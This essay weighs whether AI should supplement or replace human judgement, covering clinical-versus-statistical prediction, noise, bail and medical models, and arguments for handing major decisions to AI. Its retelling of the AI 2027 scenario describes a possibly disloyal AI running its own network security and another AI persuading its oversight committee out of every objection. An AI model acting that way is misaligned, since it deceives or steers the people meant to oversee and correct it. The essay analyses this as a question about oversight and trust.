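# Should AI supplement human judgement or replace it?

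## What it means to supplement or to replace human judgement

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now rank job applicants, score borrowers and suggest diagnoses, and people disagree about how much human judgement should remain in such decisions. Some want AI to supplement that judgement, so that the machine searches, calculates or suggests and a person weighs the result. Others want AI to replace human judgement wherever the machine does the job better. Psychologists were already comparing clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, and by 1976 computer scientists were arguing over whether a machine should ever act as a judge or a psychiatrist. Philosophers and lawyers have since joined the debate, as have forecasters who expect AI to run companies and perhaps governments.

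The dispute concerns both deliberation and decision authority, and a person can have one without the other. Deliberation is the conscious weighing of reasons before forming a belief or making a choice. Decision authority is the power to settle what will be done, whether someone holds it formally or exercises it in practice. A junior doctor can deliberate about a patient whose treatment the consultant has already settled, and the consultant may have signed the form without deliberating. "Keeping humans in charge" might therefore mean keeping the authority, the thinking, or both, and an argument for keeping one does not automatically support keeping the other.

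### A doctor and a diagnostic system

Suppose a doctor in an emergency department sees a patient with chest pain. The hospital has a diagnostic system that reads the heart trace, the blood results and the patient's records. The hospital could give that system any of four roles.

1. The system informs. It displays the results, the illnesses that fit them and how similar patients fared. The doctor makes the diagnosis.
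2. The system recommends. It names one diagnosis and one treatment, and nothing happens until the doctor approves.
3. The system decides unless the doctor overrides it. It orders the treatment, which goes ahead after ten minutes if the doctor has not stopped it.
4. The system decides alone. The doctor finds out from the record, if at all.

An AI system that informs a doctor supplements the doctor's judgement, and one that decides alone replaces it. Systems that recommend a treatment, or that decide subject to an override, are harder to classify. Both keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve the machine's output, or can override it, before it takes effect. They differ in what happens when a distracted doctor does nothing, and on a busy night this difference may matter more than the doctor's formal duties. If the system needs approval, the patient goes untreated, but if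 it proceeds unless the doctor objects, the doctor has in effect agreed to the treatment.

Whether AI should supplement or replace human judgement is a question about particular decisions, so the answer can vary within one hospital. The same system could decide alone which blood samples to rerun, but only inform the doctor about a suspected cancer.

### Authority on paper and authority in practice

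The four roles describe what the hospital's rules permit, but what happens on the ward can be quite different, because whoever arranges a choice has already done some of the choosing. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the business executive Tony Bader describes this gap through a recruiter reviewing a shortlist that AI drew up, a credit officer studying a risk score and a procurement director looking at a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the outcome, but the system has already filtered the evidence, ordered the options and set the default, so the signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the decision.

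Practical authority can pass to a machine without anyone seizing it, even while people keep formal authority. In Bader's account, deference becomes routine because the recommendation is clear, the deadline is close and a challenge takes extra work. Deference here means accepting a verdict because of who or what gave it, not because one has seen the reasons. It can be sensible, as when patients defer to their doctors. If managers must also justify departing from the machine's advice but not following it, oversight becomes a formality. Bader argues this from how offices work and doesn't measure how often approvers follow the recommendation, so the argument shows that formal and practical authority can separate, but not how often they do.

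In the doctor's case, even a system that only informs can steer the diagnosis if it lists fifteen illnesses and the doctor reads only the top three. A sceptical doctor with ten minutes to override the system might hold more practical authority than a tired one whose approval the rules require. Two questions help to show who holds that authority. Would the treatment have changed if the doctor had disagreed? And would the doctor have disagreed if the system had ranked a different illness first? If the answer to both is yes, the doctor has a working veto, but the system's ranking largely determines when the doctor will use it.

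A high rate of agreement between a person and an AI system is little evidence of whether the system supplements or replaces the person's judgement. A doctor who approves 98 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without checking, or may be checking each one carefully and finding that the system is right 98 times. To tell which, we have to look at the cases where the system was wrong.

Bader's remedy is to record the system's influence on the decision as well as the approval. The record would include what the system ranked, what it left out, and what it presented as the default. Approvers would also need access to the alternatives and a workable way to challenge the recommendation.

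### Handing off decisions and handing off trust

Forecasters of advanced AI use two terms for what people give up as machines take over more of the work. A decision handoff means letting AI decide, either formally or because the human approver accepts whatever it recommends. A trust handoff means putting AI in a position where it could do serious harm if it chose to, and relying on it not to.

Programmers already hand off both trust and decisions to AI on a small scale. Letting a coding assistant write most of a program requires some trust, since a capable assistant could insert a security hole that the programmer would never notice. A programmer who states only the broad goal and accepts every suggestion that doesn't look absurd within two seconds has also handed off decisions.

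*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, provides the large examples. In it, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 work inside an AI company's data centres. Agent-4 helps run the security of the network that contains it, advises the company's leaders and designs its own successor. It seems loyal, but if it is not, the company is lost, and quite possibly the world. This makes it a trust handoff, even though human executives still make the decisions. Later, a system named Safer-4 obeys a human oversight committee, so people formally remain in control. Safer-4 negotiates a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart, which the committee approves. Every earlier objection had ended with the system patiently explaining why the members were wrong, and the members agreeing. This is a decision handoff, and it happened without any change to the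 rules.

An AI system with the authority to make decisions often also has the power to do serious harm. A hospital that lets a system manage its patients' care, on evidence that it outperforms the staff, also gives it the means to kill those patients. But a system can have the authority without the power, or the power without the authority. A system that guards the hospital's computer network could do terrible damage even if doctors make every clinical decision. A system that sets the order in which a clinic sends its reminder letters does make a decision, but it has little opportunity to do harm.

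An AI's trustworthiness is not enough to justify handing a decision over to it. A charity's board might reject a candidate for chief executive who would never lie to the board or resist dismissal, because the candidate wants the charity to pursue different goals or is too willing to take risks. A diagnostic system could likewise be honest and obedient but give more weight to length of life, and less to comfort, than its patients would want.

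Critics find the terms hard to define, especially "trust handoff". A company's employees could wreck it if they all conspired, and its shareholders rarely watch them, but it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust. Incentives and rival interests hold the company together. The critics suspect that the test "could do serious harm" covers almost any economy that relies on AI. That would let people defend a weak claim (all the AIs together could do damage if they coordinated) and then move to a much stronger one (a reckless transfer of power is inevitable). They also doubt that anyone will face a choice that feels like handing off trust, and would prefer to ask how much oversight there is, how good the checks are, and whether one AI holds power or many competing ones do.

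Defenders of the terms accept that they are hard to measure but think they are still meaningful. They argue that people have not handed off trust until the machines are capable enough to do harm if that trust is misplaced. The critics seem right that it is misleading to describe the handoff as a single moment. The distinction still holds as a matter of degree, provided one specifies which decisions are involved and what harm the system could do.

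A president might make every decision personally but rely on an AI for all the briefings and analysis. That looks a lot like a disguised decision handoff. The president would be in the same position as Bader's recruiter, but with more power.

### Accuracy, value and right

Arguments about supplementing and replacing tend to mix three questions. Who judges more accurately? Whose reasoning has value in itself? Who may rightfully decide?

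Accuracy is the easiest of these to assess, at least where somebody can check the answers. Researchers can give a doctor and an AI system the same thousand patients and count the errors each makes. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed such comparisons in the 1950s and found that statistical rules generally did at least as well as clinicians. But counting errors requires an agreed standard, like the one for whether a patient has a blocked artery. There may be no such standard for whether an eighty-five-year-old should have surgery, because the right answer depends partly on what that patient cares about.

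Comparing outcomes cannot settle whether reasoning has value in itself. Two doctors might always give the same correct diagnosis, one by working it out and the other by reading it off a screen, and their patients would recover equally well. People who value understanding for its own sake will think the first doctor has something the second lacks, while people who think it mattered only because doctors once needed it to get diagnoses right will see no loss.

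The right to decide does not depend on having the most accurate judgement. A patient may refuse an operation that everyone competent to judge recommends, and doctors respect the refusal without thinking that the patient knows more medicine than they do. If authority always went to the most accurate judge, the patient's refusal would not count.

The argument that a machine should decide because it is more accurate assumes that accuracy gives someone the right to decide, which is reasonable in many cases. Those who want a human to decide because human reasoning is valuable also make an assumption, since they must think this value justifies the choice even though other people often bear the consequences of the human's mistakes. Much of the disagreement about AI and judgement is over when these assumptions hold.

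### Where the argument came from

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) gave an early and influential statement of the supplementing view. He borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, evaluate the results and step in when something very improbable happened. Machines would do the routine work that prepares for decisions. They would also do some diagnosis, but with a "clearly secondary status".

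In 1957 Licklider tried to record what he did during working hours, and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He admitted that one man observing himself was a poor sample, but feared the result was typical.

Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does, and that the 15 years he allowed for working together "may be 10 or 500". His case relied on people and machines being good at different things, so it weakens as machines become good at more things. He also did not count a system as symbiosis if its human operators were left with whatever the engineers had failed to automate. That description may fit some jobs that now consist of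 approving a machine's output.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted people to understand complex situations better as well as solve problems faster. He imagined an architect at a three-foot screen, designing a building with the help of a computer "clerk". The clerk draws the hillside, revises the excavation and calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect thinks up the layouts and decides what to do about the window. Engelbart proposed to improve the whole combination of a trained person and their tools, language and methods. On that view, a machine that designed the building unaided would have left much of his goal unmet, because nobody would have understood more than before.

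Joseph Weizenbaum argued that some tasks should never be given to computers, even if computers would do them better. In 1966, as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he created ELIZA, which The Guardian (2023) describes as the first chatbot, and gave it the role of a psychotherapist. Users attributed human qualities to it, and their credulity helped turn him into a critic. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which is a programmable computation, from choosing, which is the product of judgement and so involves emotions and other non-mathematical factors. *Judging Computation* quotes a passage in which he allowed that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements but said they "ought not be given such tasks".

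Weizenbaum's book contains more than one argument for this conclusion. One is that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so people ought not to give them "tasks that demand wisdom", a line quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*. That objection would no longer apply if somebody built a wise machine, but the argument he pressed in his quarrel with the computer scientist John McCarthy still would. *A Response to John McCarthy* (Weizenbaum, 1976) set no limit on how intelligent a computer might become. He held that a computer learns about the world so differently from a person that its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. He feared that machine psychotherapy would lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and that the harm to human culture would be too great to accept even if the treatment "cured" them. He pointed out that lobotomy also "cures"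 certain disorders.

McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, had written a hostile review charging that Weizenbaum's book took its rhetoric and political assumptions from the new left, and linking it to academic politics at MIT. Weizenbaum called such tactics "simply indecent". McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, made some concession on the political remark. He argued that people who are deaf and blind arrive at a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's, so unusual experience need not make a mind alien. He also argued that lobotomy does not cure people if it destroys essential parts of their personality. He asked why it would be immoral to try to build a program that gives psychiatric treatment, if its makers took the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects, though he thought such work premature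 and had no candidate program to support. His Stanford colleague Bruce Buchanan (1976), in the calmer *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought the book could sharpen its readers' moral criteria, but replied that competent physicians and managers learn the limits of their tools before using them.

McCarthy's point about lobotomy is a good one, and it narrows the dispute. If damage to a patient's self-image counts as a side-effect, a careful trial could look for it, and part of Weizenbaum's fear becomes a testable prediction. But no trial of individual patients would detect a slow change in how a whole culture thinks of people, which was the harm Weizenbaum put first.

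Four positions have grown out of these arguments. Advocates of replacement would give each decision to whichever judge, human or AI, has the better record, and some would include the most important decisions a society makes. Defenders of human deliberation hold that working through the reasons oneself has a value that accuracy scores don't measure. Advocates of combination want people and machines to judge together, hoping for complementarity, in which the pair decides better than either would alone. Others would keep authority with people for now. They accept that AI may one day deserve it, but want to transfer it in stages, as evidence accumulates that the systems can be trusted.

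## The case for replacement: rules and models that predict better than experts

Advocates of replacement point out that researchers have been giving experts and formulas the same cases since the 1920s, and that the formulas have mostly predicted as well as the experts or better. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe the earliest comparison they know of, which concerned parole in Illinois. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 3,000 offenders who had left prison on parole, listed 21 facts about each, such as the crime, the sentence and earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed and much worse at predicting who would fail, and they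 left a sizeable share of the cases undecided.

Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) brought together about 20 of these studies. Meehl asked how people should combine information once they have it. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the evidence over, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, someone puts the evidence through a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a table, which always turns the same inputs into the same answer. An equation can use subjective evidence, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", as well as test scores.

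According to Grove and Meehl, the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in all of those early studies. In one, from 1943, college counsellors predicted new students' grades, and their predictions were compared with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, plus further tests, an eight-page form covering each student's hobbies and home, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

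Grove, Zald and colleagues published a much larger count in 2000. Their paper, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on matters from psychiatric diagnosis to bankruptcy, and found mechanical methods about 10 per cent more accurate on average. In Grove and Meehl's summary, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were clearly more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were close to ties. A clear difference meant a gap about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent of cases right. The eight studies that favoured the experts had nothing obvious in common, so they did not reveal a speciality in which human judgement could be relied on to do better. The experts' experience made little or no difference.

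Experts and formulas tied in nearly half of the studies, and accuracy alone gives no reason to replace an expert who does as well as a formula. Grove and Meehl counted ties in the formula's favor because formulas are cheap. Meehl had once calculated that making a decision by case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. If only accuracy and cost matter, the formula should replace the expert even when the two tie.

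Many clinicians replied that the dispute was unnecessary because they used both methods. Grove and Meehl thought this was an evasion. If the equation predicts that Jones will do well at dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, the school cannot both admit and reject Jones. It could average the two forecasts, but then it would be using a formula.

### Why crude rules do so well

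In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that finding the best possible weight for each piece of evidence explains little of why formulas predict better than experts. He studied linear models, which multiply each piece of evidence by a weight and add up the results. A "proper" model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An "improper" one sets its weights more crudely, for instance by making them all equal.

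One of Dawes's cases was graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon, where the task was to predict how the faculty would later rate each student. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.38 for a proper model using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the student's college, and 0.48 when those three things were weighted equally. The committee's figure is shaky because it comes from only 23 of the 111 students, but the same pattern appears in larger studies.

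Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then chose the weights at random. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour, and built 10,000 random models for each set of data. The table gives the average correlation between prediction and outcome in four of their examples.

| What was predicted | Human judges | Model of each judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
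|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

A "model of each judge" is a linear model fitted to an expert's predictions, rather than to the actual outcomes, and then used in place of the expert. In the study of neurosis and psychosis, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built such models for 29 clinical psychologists, and 26 of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. Random weights did about as well as the experts' own, or better, so the experts' policies seem to have contributed little beyond knowing which way each piece of evidence pointed. This weakens an earlier explanation, more flattering to the experts, that they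 may have had a sound policy but applied it inconsistently, and that the models removed the inconsistency.

Two formulas that give the same measures very different weights can still rank people similarly. Suppose an admissions office has two uncorrelated measures, X and Y, each with a variance of 1. One official ranks applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The two totals have a covariance of 2 + 2 = 4 and a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 each, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.5, as grades and test scores might, the totals correlate at about 0.93, and the two officials will admit mostly the same people.

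Weights anywhere near the best ones give almost the same predictions, which statisticians call the flat maximum. The philosophers Bishop and Trout list three conditions for this in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*. The outcome must be hard to predict by any method, each clue must be reasonably informative, and the clues must overlap somewhat. Forecasts about people often meet all three. Equal weights can even beat fitted ones, as they did in three rows of the table, because a model fitted to a small sample also fits chance patterns in that sample.

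One of Dawes's models predicts whether a couple are happy without using any weights. It subtracts how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 couples who described themselves as happy, only two argued more often than they had sex, while all 12 unhappy couples did. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the story and warns that the question about happiness should come before the count. In one later study that asked it afterwards, a participant decided to get a divorce after seeing the totals.

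Experts are still useful. Dawes argued that people are good at deciding what to look for and at describing what they see, but bad at combining that information. The trick, as he and Corrigan put it, is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In a 1972 study, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived. But a statistical model that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival.

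The original case for replacement was for replacing only the last step of a judgement and leaving the earlier ones to people. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullet the police should use. Police chiefs and their opponents argued for and against particular bullets, with a ballistics expert on each side. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what they wanted from a bullet, and asked the ballistics experts how each bullet performed on those points. The policymakers could not agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers gave every point equal weight. The bullet chosen this way stopped an attacker more effectively than the one then in use and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

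### Noise

When two experts give different answers to the same question, or one expert gives different answers on different days, at least one of the answers must be wrong. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein called this unwanted variation "noise" in their 2021 book of that title, and argued that organisations greatly underestimate it. Executives at one insurance company guessed that two of their underwriters pricing the same risk would typically differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

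Noise is different from bias. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is biased, and one that gives a new weight each time somebody steps on it is noisy. The two add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance

To see why, we can write each judgement as the truth, plus a constant error (the bias), plus a wobble that averages zero. Squaring the total error gives the bias squared, the wobble squared, and a multiple of the bias times the wobble. Over many judgements, that last term averages zero because the wobble does, and the wobble squared averages to the noise variance (the square of the noise's standard deviation).

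A biased rule can have a lower mean squared error than an unbiased judge. If a judge is right on average but the judgements scatter with a standard deviation of 20 points, the judge's mean squared error is 0² + 20² = 400. If a rule is always 10 points too high, its error is 10² + 0² = 100, a quarter of the judge's.

The example makes the rule look somewhat better than a real one would. A real rule leaves things out, so the size of its mistakes varies from case to case, which adds to its error even though it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Using squared error is also a choice. It counts one mistake of 20 points as heavily as four mistakes of 10, which makes sense for a drug dose but perhaps not for marking an essay.

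An organisation can also cut noise without replacing anybody. If four equally noisy judges work independently and the organisation averages their answers, the noise variance falls from 400 to 100, level with the rule. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend this kind of averaging where a good rule isn't available. But it means paying four judges, and few courts or hospitals could do that for every case.

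### Judging reasoning by its results

Bishop and Trout turned these findings into a theory of good reasoning. They think a parole board would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and hand its cases to a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve". This conflicts with the way philosophers have usually judged reasoning, which is by whether a person's belief fits their evidence and whether they have weighed that evidence properly. By that standard, the board ought to gather everything relevant, consider it carefully and draw on its long experience.

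*Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, the book that chapter comes from, argues that people reason well when they spend their limited mental effort on reliable methods applied to problems that matter. A method is reliable if it gives a high proportion of true answers across the range of situations in which someone would use it. It should also be quick, because time spent on one case can't be spent on another. The problems must be significant because a person could collect any number of truths by counting blades of grass. On this view, a method is good if it dependably produces important truths with little effort, even if the person using it can't explain why it works.

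Nobody fully understands how an experienced parole officer reaches a verdict, so the unease many people feel about trusting a rule that nobody fully understands is no reason to favour human deliberation by default. Bishop and Trout observe that the rule at least is "a mystery with a better track record". They also argue that the choice has moral stakes, because an unreliable judgement about violence can keep a harmless person locked up or release someone who goes on to kill. Dawes was blunter, calling it "cheating the people we serve" to use a worse method because a better one feels cold.

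The theory is most persuasive where people agree on which truths matter. It depends heavily on that judgement of significance, though, and no formula supplies it. A parole board that cares only about reoffending is looking for different truths from one that also cares about remorse, and accurate predictions about reoffending can't settle which board is right.

### From formulas to learned models

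Meehl's formulas used a few inputs that people had chosen. Machine learning let researchers leave much more of the work to the computer. The best-known attempt to show how this could improve an important public decision is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. In New York, state law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. Kleinberg's team trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, using the defendant's record and the current charge but not race. They estimated that releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail,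 or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released missed court.

The team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it too outperformed them, much as Goldberg's models had outperformed his psychologists. All of these results come from simulations on past cases, so they don't show how real judges would respond to the scores.

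Today's AI systems can read, write and argue as well as classify, so researchers can compare them with experts on whole pieces of professional work. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI*, describes two such comparisons. In one, Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, gave legal research tasks to lawyers, ChatGPT and several specialised legal tools, and scored the answers for accuracy, authoritativeness and appropriateness. The lawyers, who could use digital search tools, scored 69 per cent, ChatGPT 74 per cent and the specialised tools between 76 and 78 per cent. Critics complained that the company had left out the legal tools that firms use most. That is a fair criticism of the ranking among tools, but it does little to explain why the lawyers scored lower than the tools tested.

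In the other comparison, business professors at New York University and Emory University tested adverts for beauty products, some made by human experts and some entirely by AI. The AI adverts raised click-through rates by 19 per cent in an online trial. But when people learned that AI had made an advert, they became almost a third less likely to buy the product.

These results extend the old argument but also change it. Dawes's formulas were reassuring because people still decided what to look for, but a system that researches a legal question from scratch decides that itself. The argument from noise doesn't automatically carry over either, because an equation gives the same answer every time, while a chatbot may give a different one if the user rephrases the question. Burgess could check who had broken parole, but the score in the legal comparison depended on what its graders valued in a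 research report.

Collins has long argued for giving more decisions to AI. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (2026), Collins still thinks people should capture the benefits that Meehl's successors documented, but now also worries that competition between companies and between states could push adoption on until humans no longer have a part in the decisions. This could happen without anyone choosing it, even if each handover passed a test of accuracy.

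### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection. In his example, an equation uses a professor's age, temperament and habits to predict a 90 per cent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the equation. Broken legs are so rare that the data behind it contained none, so it leaves out a fact that outweighs everything it includes.

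Defenders of formulas accept the broken-leg example but doubt that experts can tell decisive facts from minor ones. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the experts had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less, so they could have noticed decisive facts that the formula missed. If such facts were common and experts were good at recognising them, the experts should have won more than 8 of the 136 studies.

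Extra information can even make judgement worse. Bishop and Trout cite several studies in which people choosing candidates from a file did worse when they also held an unstructured interview, which leaves a vivid impression that feels like knowledge. Making an exception to a rule for one person can also harm another. Dawes pointed out that a university that admits a low-scoring applicant for a special talent must reject someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

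Still, there is good evidence that experts sometimes see what a formula cannot. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) studied 2,893 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the gut. Hospitals can use a standard risk score with nine inputs to help decide which of these patients to admit. The researchers grouped patients who had identical values on all nine inputs, so any rule using only those inputs would have to treat everyone in a group alike. If doctors had nothing to add, their choices about whom to admit within a group would have been unrelated to who later came to harm. The two did seem to be related, though most of the 669 groups contained only a handful of patients, too few to say much about any single group.

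In a simpler test with a clearer result, the doctors' decisions still predicted harm among patients with the same overall score. This held at most score levels, including just above and just below the recommended threshold for admission. Doctors, unlike the score, can examine the patient. The result shows that replacing them with this score would lose information. But it doesn't show that doctors should decide alone, because Alur and colleagues also found the risk scores highly competitive with the doctors overall.

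The defenders' natural answer is to give the machine the missing information. That was hard in Meehl's day, when a rare fact had to appear in the data often enough for a model to assign it a weight. A modern language model doesn't need many examples of professors with broken legs, because its training text includes a great deal about legs and cinemas. If it is told about the accident, it will revise the forecast. The objection then holds only when nobody tells the model and it has no other way to get the information. For example, someone may still have to be in the room to notice that a patient's skin looks wrong, as an experienced nurse would.

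### Outcomes that nobody sees

A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the data have no outcomes for the defendants the judge jailed, comparing a model with that judge can be misleading.

A judge might see two defendants with identical records, release the one who is calm in court, and jail the other, who threatens a witness in the corridor. If the calm defendant returns for trial, a model trained only on released defendants would rate people with this record as safe and recommend releasing both. Because the data would omit the second defendant's behaviour, the model could appear better than the judge in testing but do worse in practice.

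Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way around this problem. In New York, which judge hears a case depends largely on chance, and some judges are much more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers know the outcomes for all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they can let the model choose 10 of them to jail and compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. The defendants the model left free missed court less often than those the strict judges released.

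That reply is strong on whom to jail but weaker on whom to release, because the method provides no evidence about defendants whom even the lenient judges kept in jail. The headline figures assume that these defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. The gains largely remained when the researchers varied that assumption, but a city that wanted to jail 40 per cent fewer people would be relying on the assumption.

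Hidden outcomes may also have exaggerated how badly experts did in some of the early studies. Dawes's Oregon committee rated its applicants and then admitted the ones it liked. The ratings of those admitted would have varied little, which limits how strongly they could correlate with later performance. The committee was probably better at telling strong applicants from weak ones than the correlation of 0.19 suggests. This can't explain every result, since the judges in the grades studies were predicting for students they had not selected and were still less accurate.

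Defenders add that people learn from the same incomplete evidence and are less likely to notice the gaps. Bishop and Trout describe a senior philosopher who takes job interviews very seriously and is proud of the colleagues hired through them. The philosopher never sees how the rejected candidates would have done, or whom the department would have hired without interviews. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that certain customers are poor tippers, gives them less attention and gets a smaller tip as a result. Researchers can at least look for gaps in a model's data and design a test around them, which hardly any committee does for its own members.

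### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can accurately predict something that isn't quite what its users care about. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) describes a serious case. American hospitals were using a commercial system to pick out patients who needed extra care. Sickness is hard to measure, so the system's makers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sick people cost more.

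In the United States, Black patients have on average had less money spent on their care than equally sick white patients, partly because they have had worse access to it. The system predicted costs well for both groups, but at a given score the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, they had about 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Choosing patients by their actual illness would have raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

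This objection is harder for the argument from accuracy to answer than the others. More cases or a better model would not have helped, since a more accurate predictor of cost would have repeated the mistake more precisely. A contest against doctors would also have missed the mistake if researchers had scored it on cost. Dawes had once dismissed the suggestion that experts might beat formulas if researchers measured something deeper than grades and diagnoses, saying that nobody had produced an example. The hospital system shows that the choice of what to measure can matter a great deal, although Obermeyer's team did not show that doctors choosing unaided would have been fairer. Click-through rates raise the same worry, since advertisers want sales.

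Installing one program in every hospital makes the problem worse because the program makes the same error everywhere, whereas the errors of a hundred doctors with different prejudices partly cancel out across a health system.

Defenders reply that the researchers could find the fault because it was in a program. They could run the system on thousands of records, compare its scores with the patients' health and trace the gap to one decision by its makers. Nobody can do that with a doctor's intuition, and doctors also rely on stand-ins, such as how articulate a patient is or how loudly they complain. Obermeyer's team then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which removed 84 per cent of the disparity they had measured. A hospital that wanted the same correction from its doctors would have to retrain each of them and check that it had worked.

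Fixing the score still depended on someone asking what it was for. In Denver, the policymakers had to say what they wanted from a bullet before anyone could use a formula to choose one. The hospitals had relied on billing records instead of deciding what their score should measure.

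## The case for handing the most important decisions to AI

When Denver chose its police bullet, people decided what they wanted and used a formula to do the adding. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that AI should eventually do both jobs for a society's most important decisions. Bentham's Bulldog is the blog of Matthew Adelstein, who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to handle very rapid AI progress.

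The essay argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI once it is ready. It also argues that the AIs in charge should reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments, instead of preserving roughly what people value now. A reader could accept either claim without the other.

### Virtue, intelligence and speed

Evolution shaped people to reproduce, which left them with limited compassion and honour. Engineers can aim for good character directly, so Bentham's Bulldog sees much less of a limit on how virtuous an AI could be. The author thinks today's models are already kinder and more reflective than people. Anthropic's AI, Claude, isn't coherent enough to be president, but if it were, the author would generally prefer its decisions to those of most presidents.

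The argument from intelligence extends Meehl's argument. Some of the hardest decisions ahead depend on facts as well as values. Rival powers might squander the resources of space by competing for them, and future technology might let a small group threaten a whole civilisation. A superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any person, should be better than people at preventing these outcomes. It would also be faster, which matters if technology advances so quickly that a committee would decide too late to prevent the damage.

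These premises have much weaker support than Meehl's did, because no AI has a record of governing anything like a country. The claim about virtue is based largely on an impression of how models answer questions, and companies train their models to answer pleasantly. The proposal depends on researchers solving alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its makers intended. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that the friendliness might be a facade if they haven't.

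### Six conditions

Before people hand over most critical decisions, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to meet six conditions.

1. Alignment. People need strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. It could come from consistently good behaviour in important situations where the AIs could have misbehaved, or from research that reveals their motives directly.
2. Philosophical aptitude. The AIs should want to find the moral truth, sometimes hold views that people don't, and change their minds when the evidence changes. Professional philosophers could judge whether they surpass the best humans.
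3. No lock-in. They should be willing to revise their values, and have no wish to fix the current ones permanently.
4. Coherence. Their preferences should be stable, and should shift only for good reasons. Current models fail this one.
5. Intelligence. It should match the decision. AIs slightly cleverer than people could make some important decisions, but most should wait until the gap is immense.
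6. Testing. The AIs should first do well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company. A period should follow in which people make the big decisions mostly in consultation with AI.

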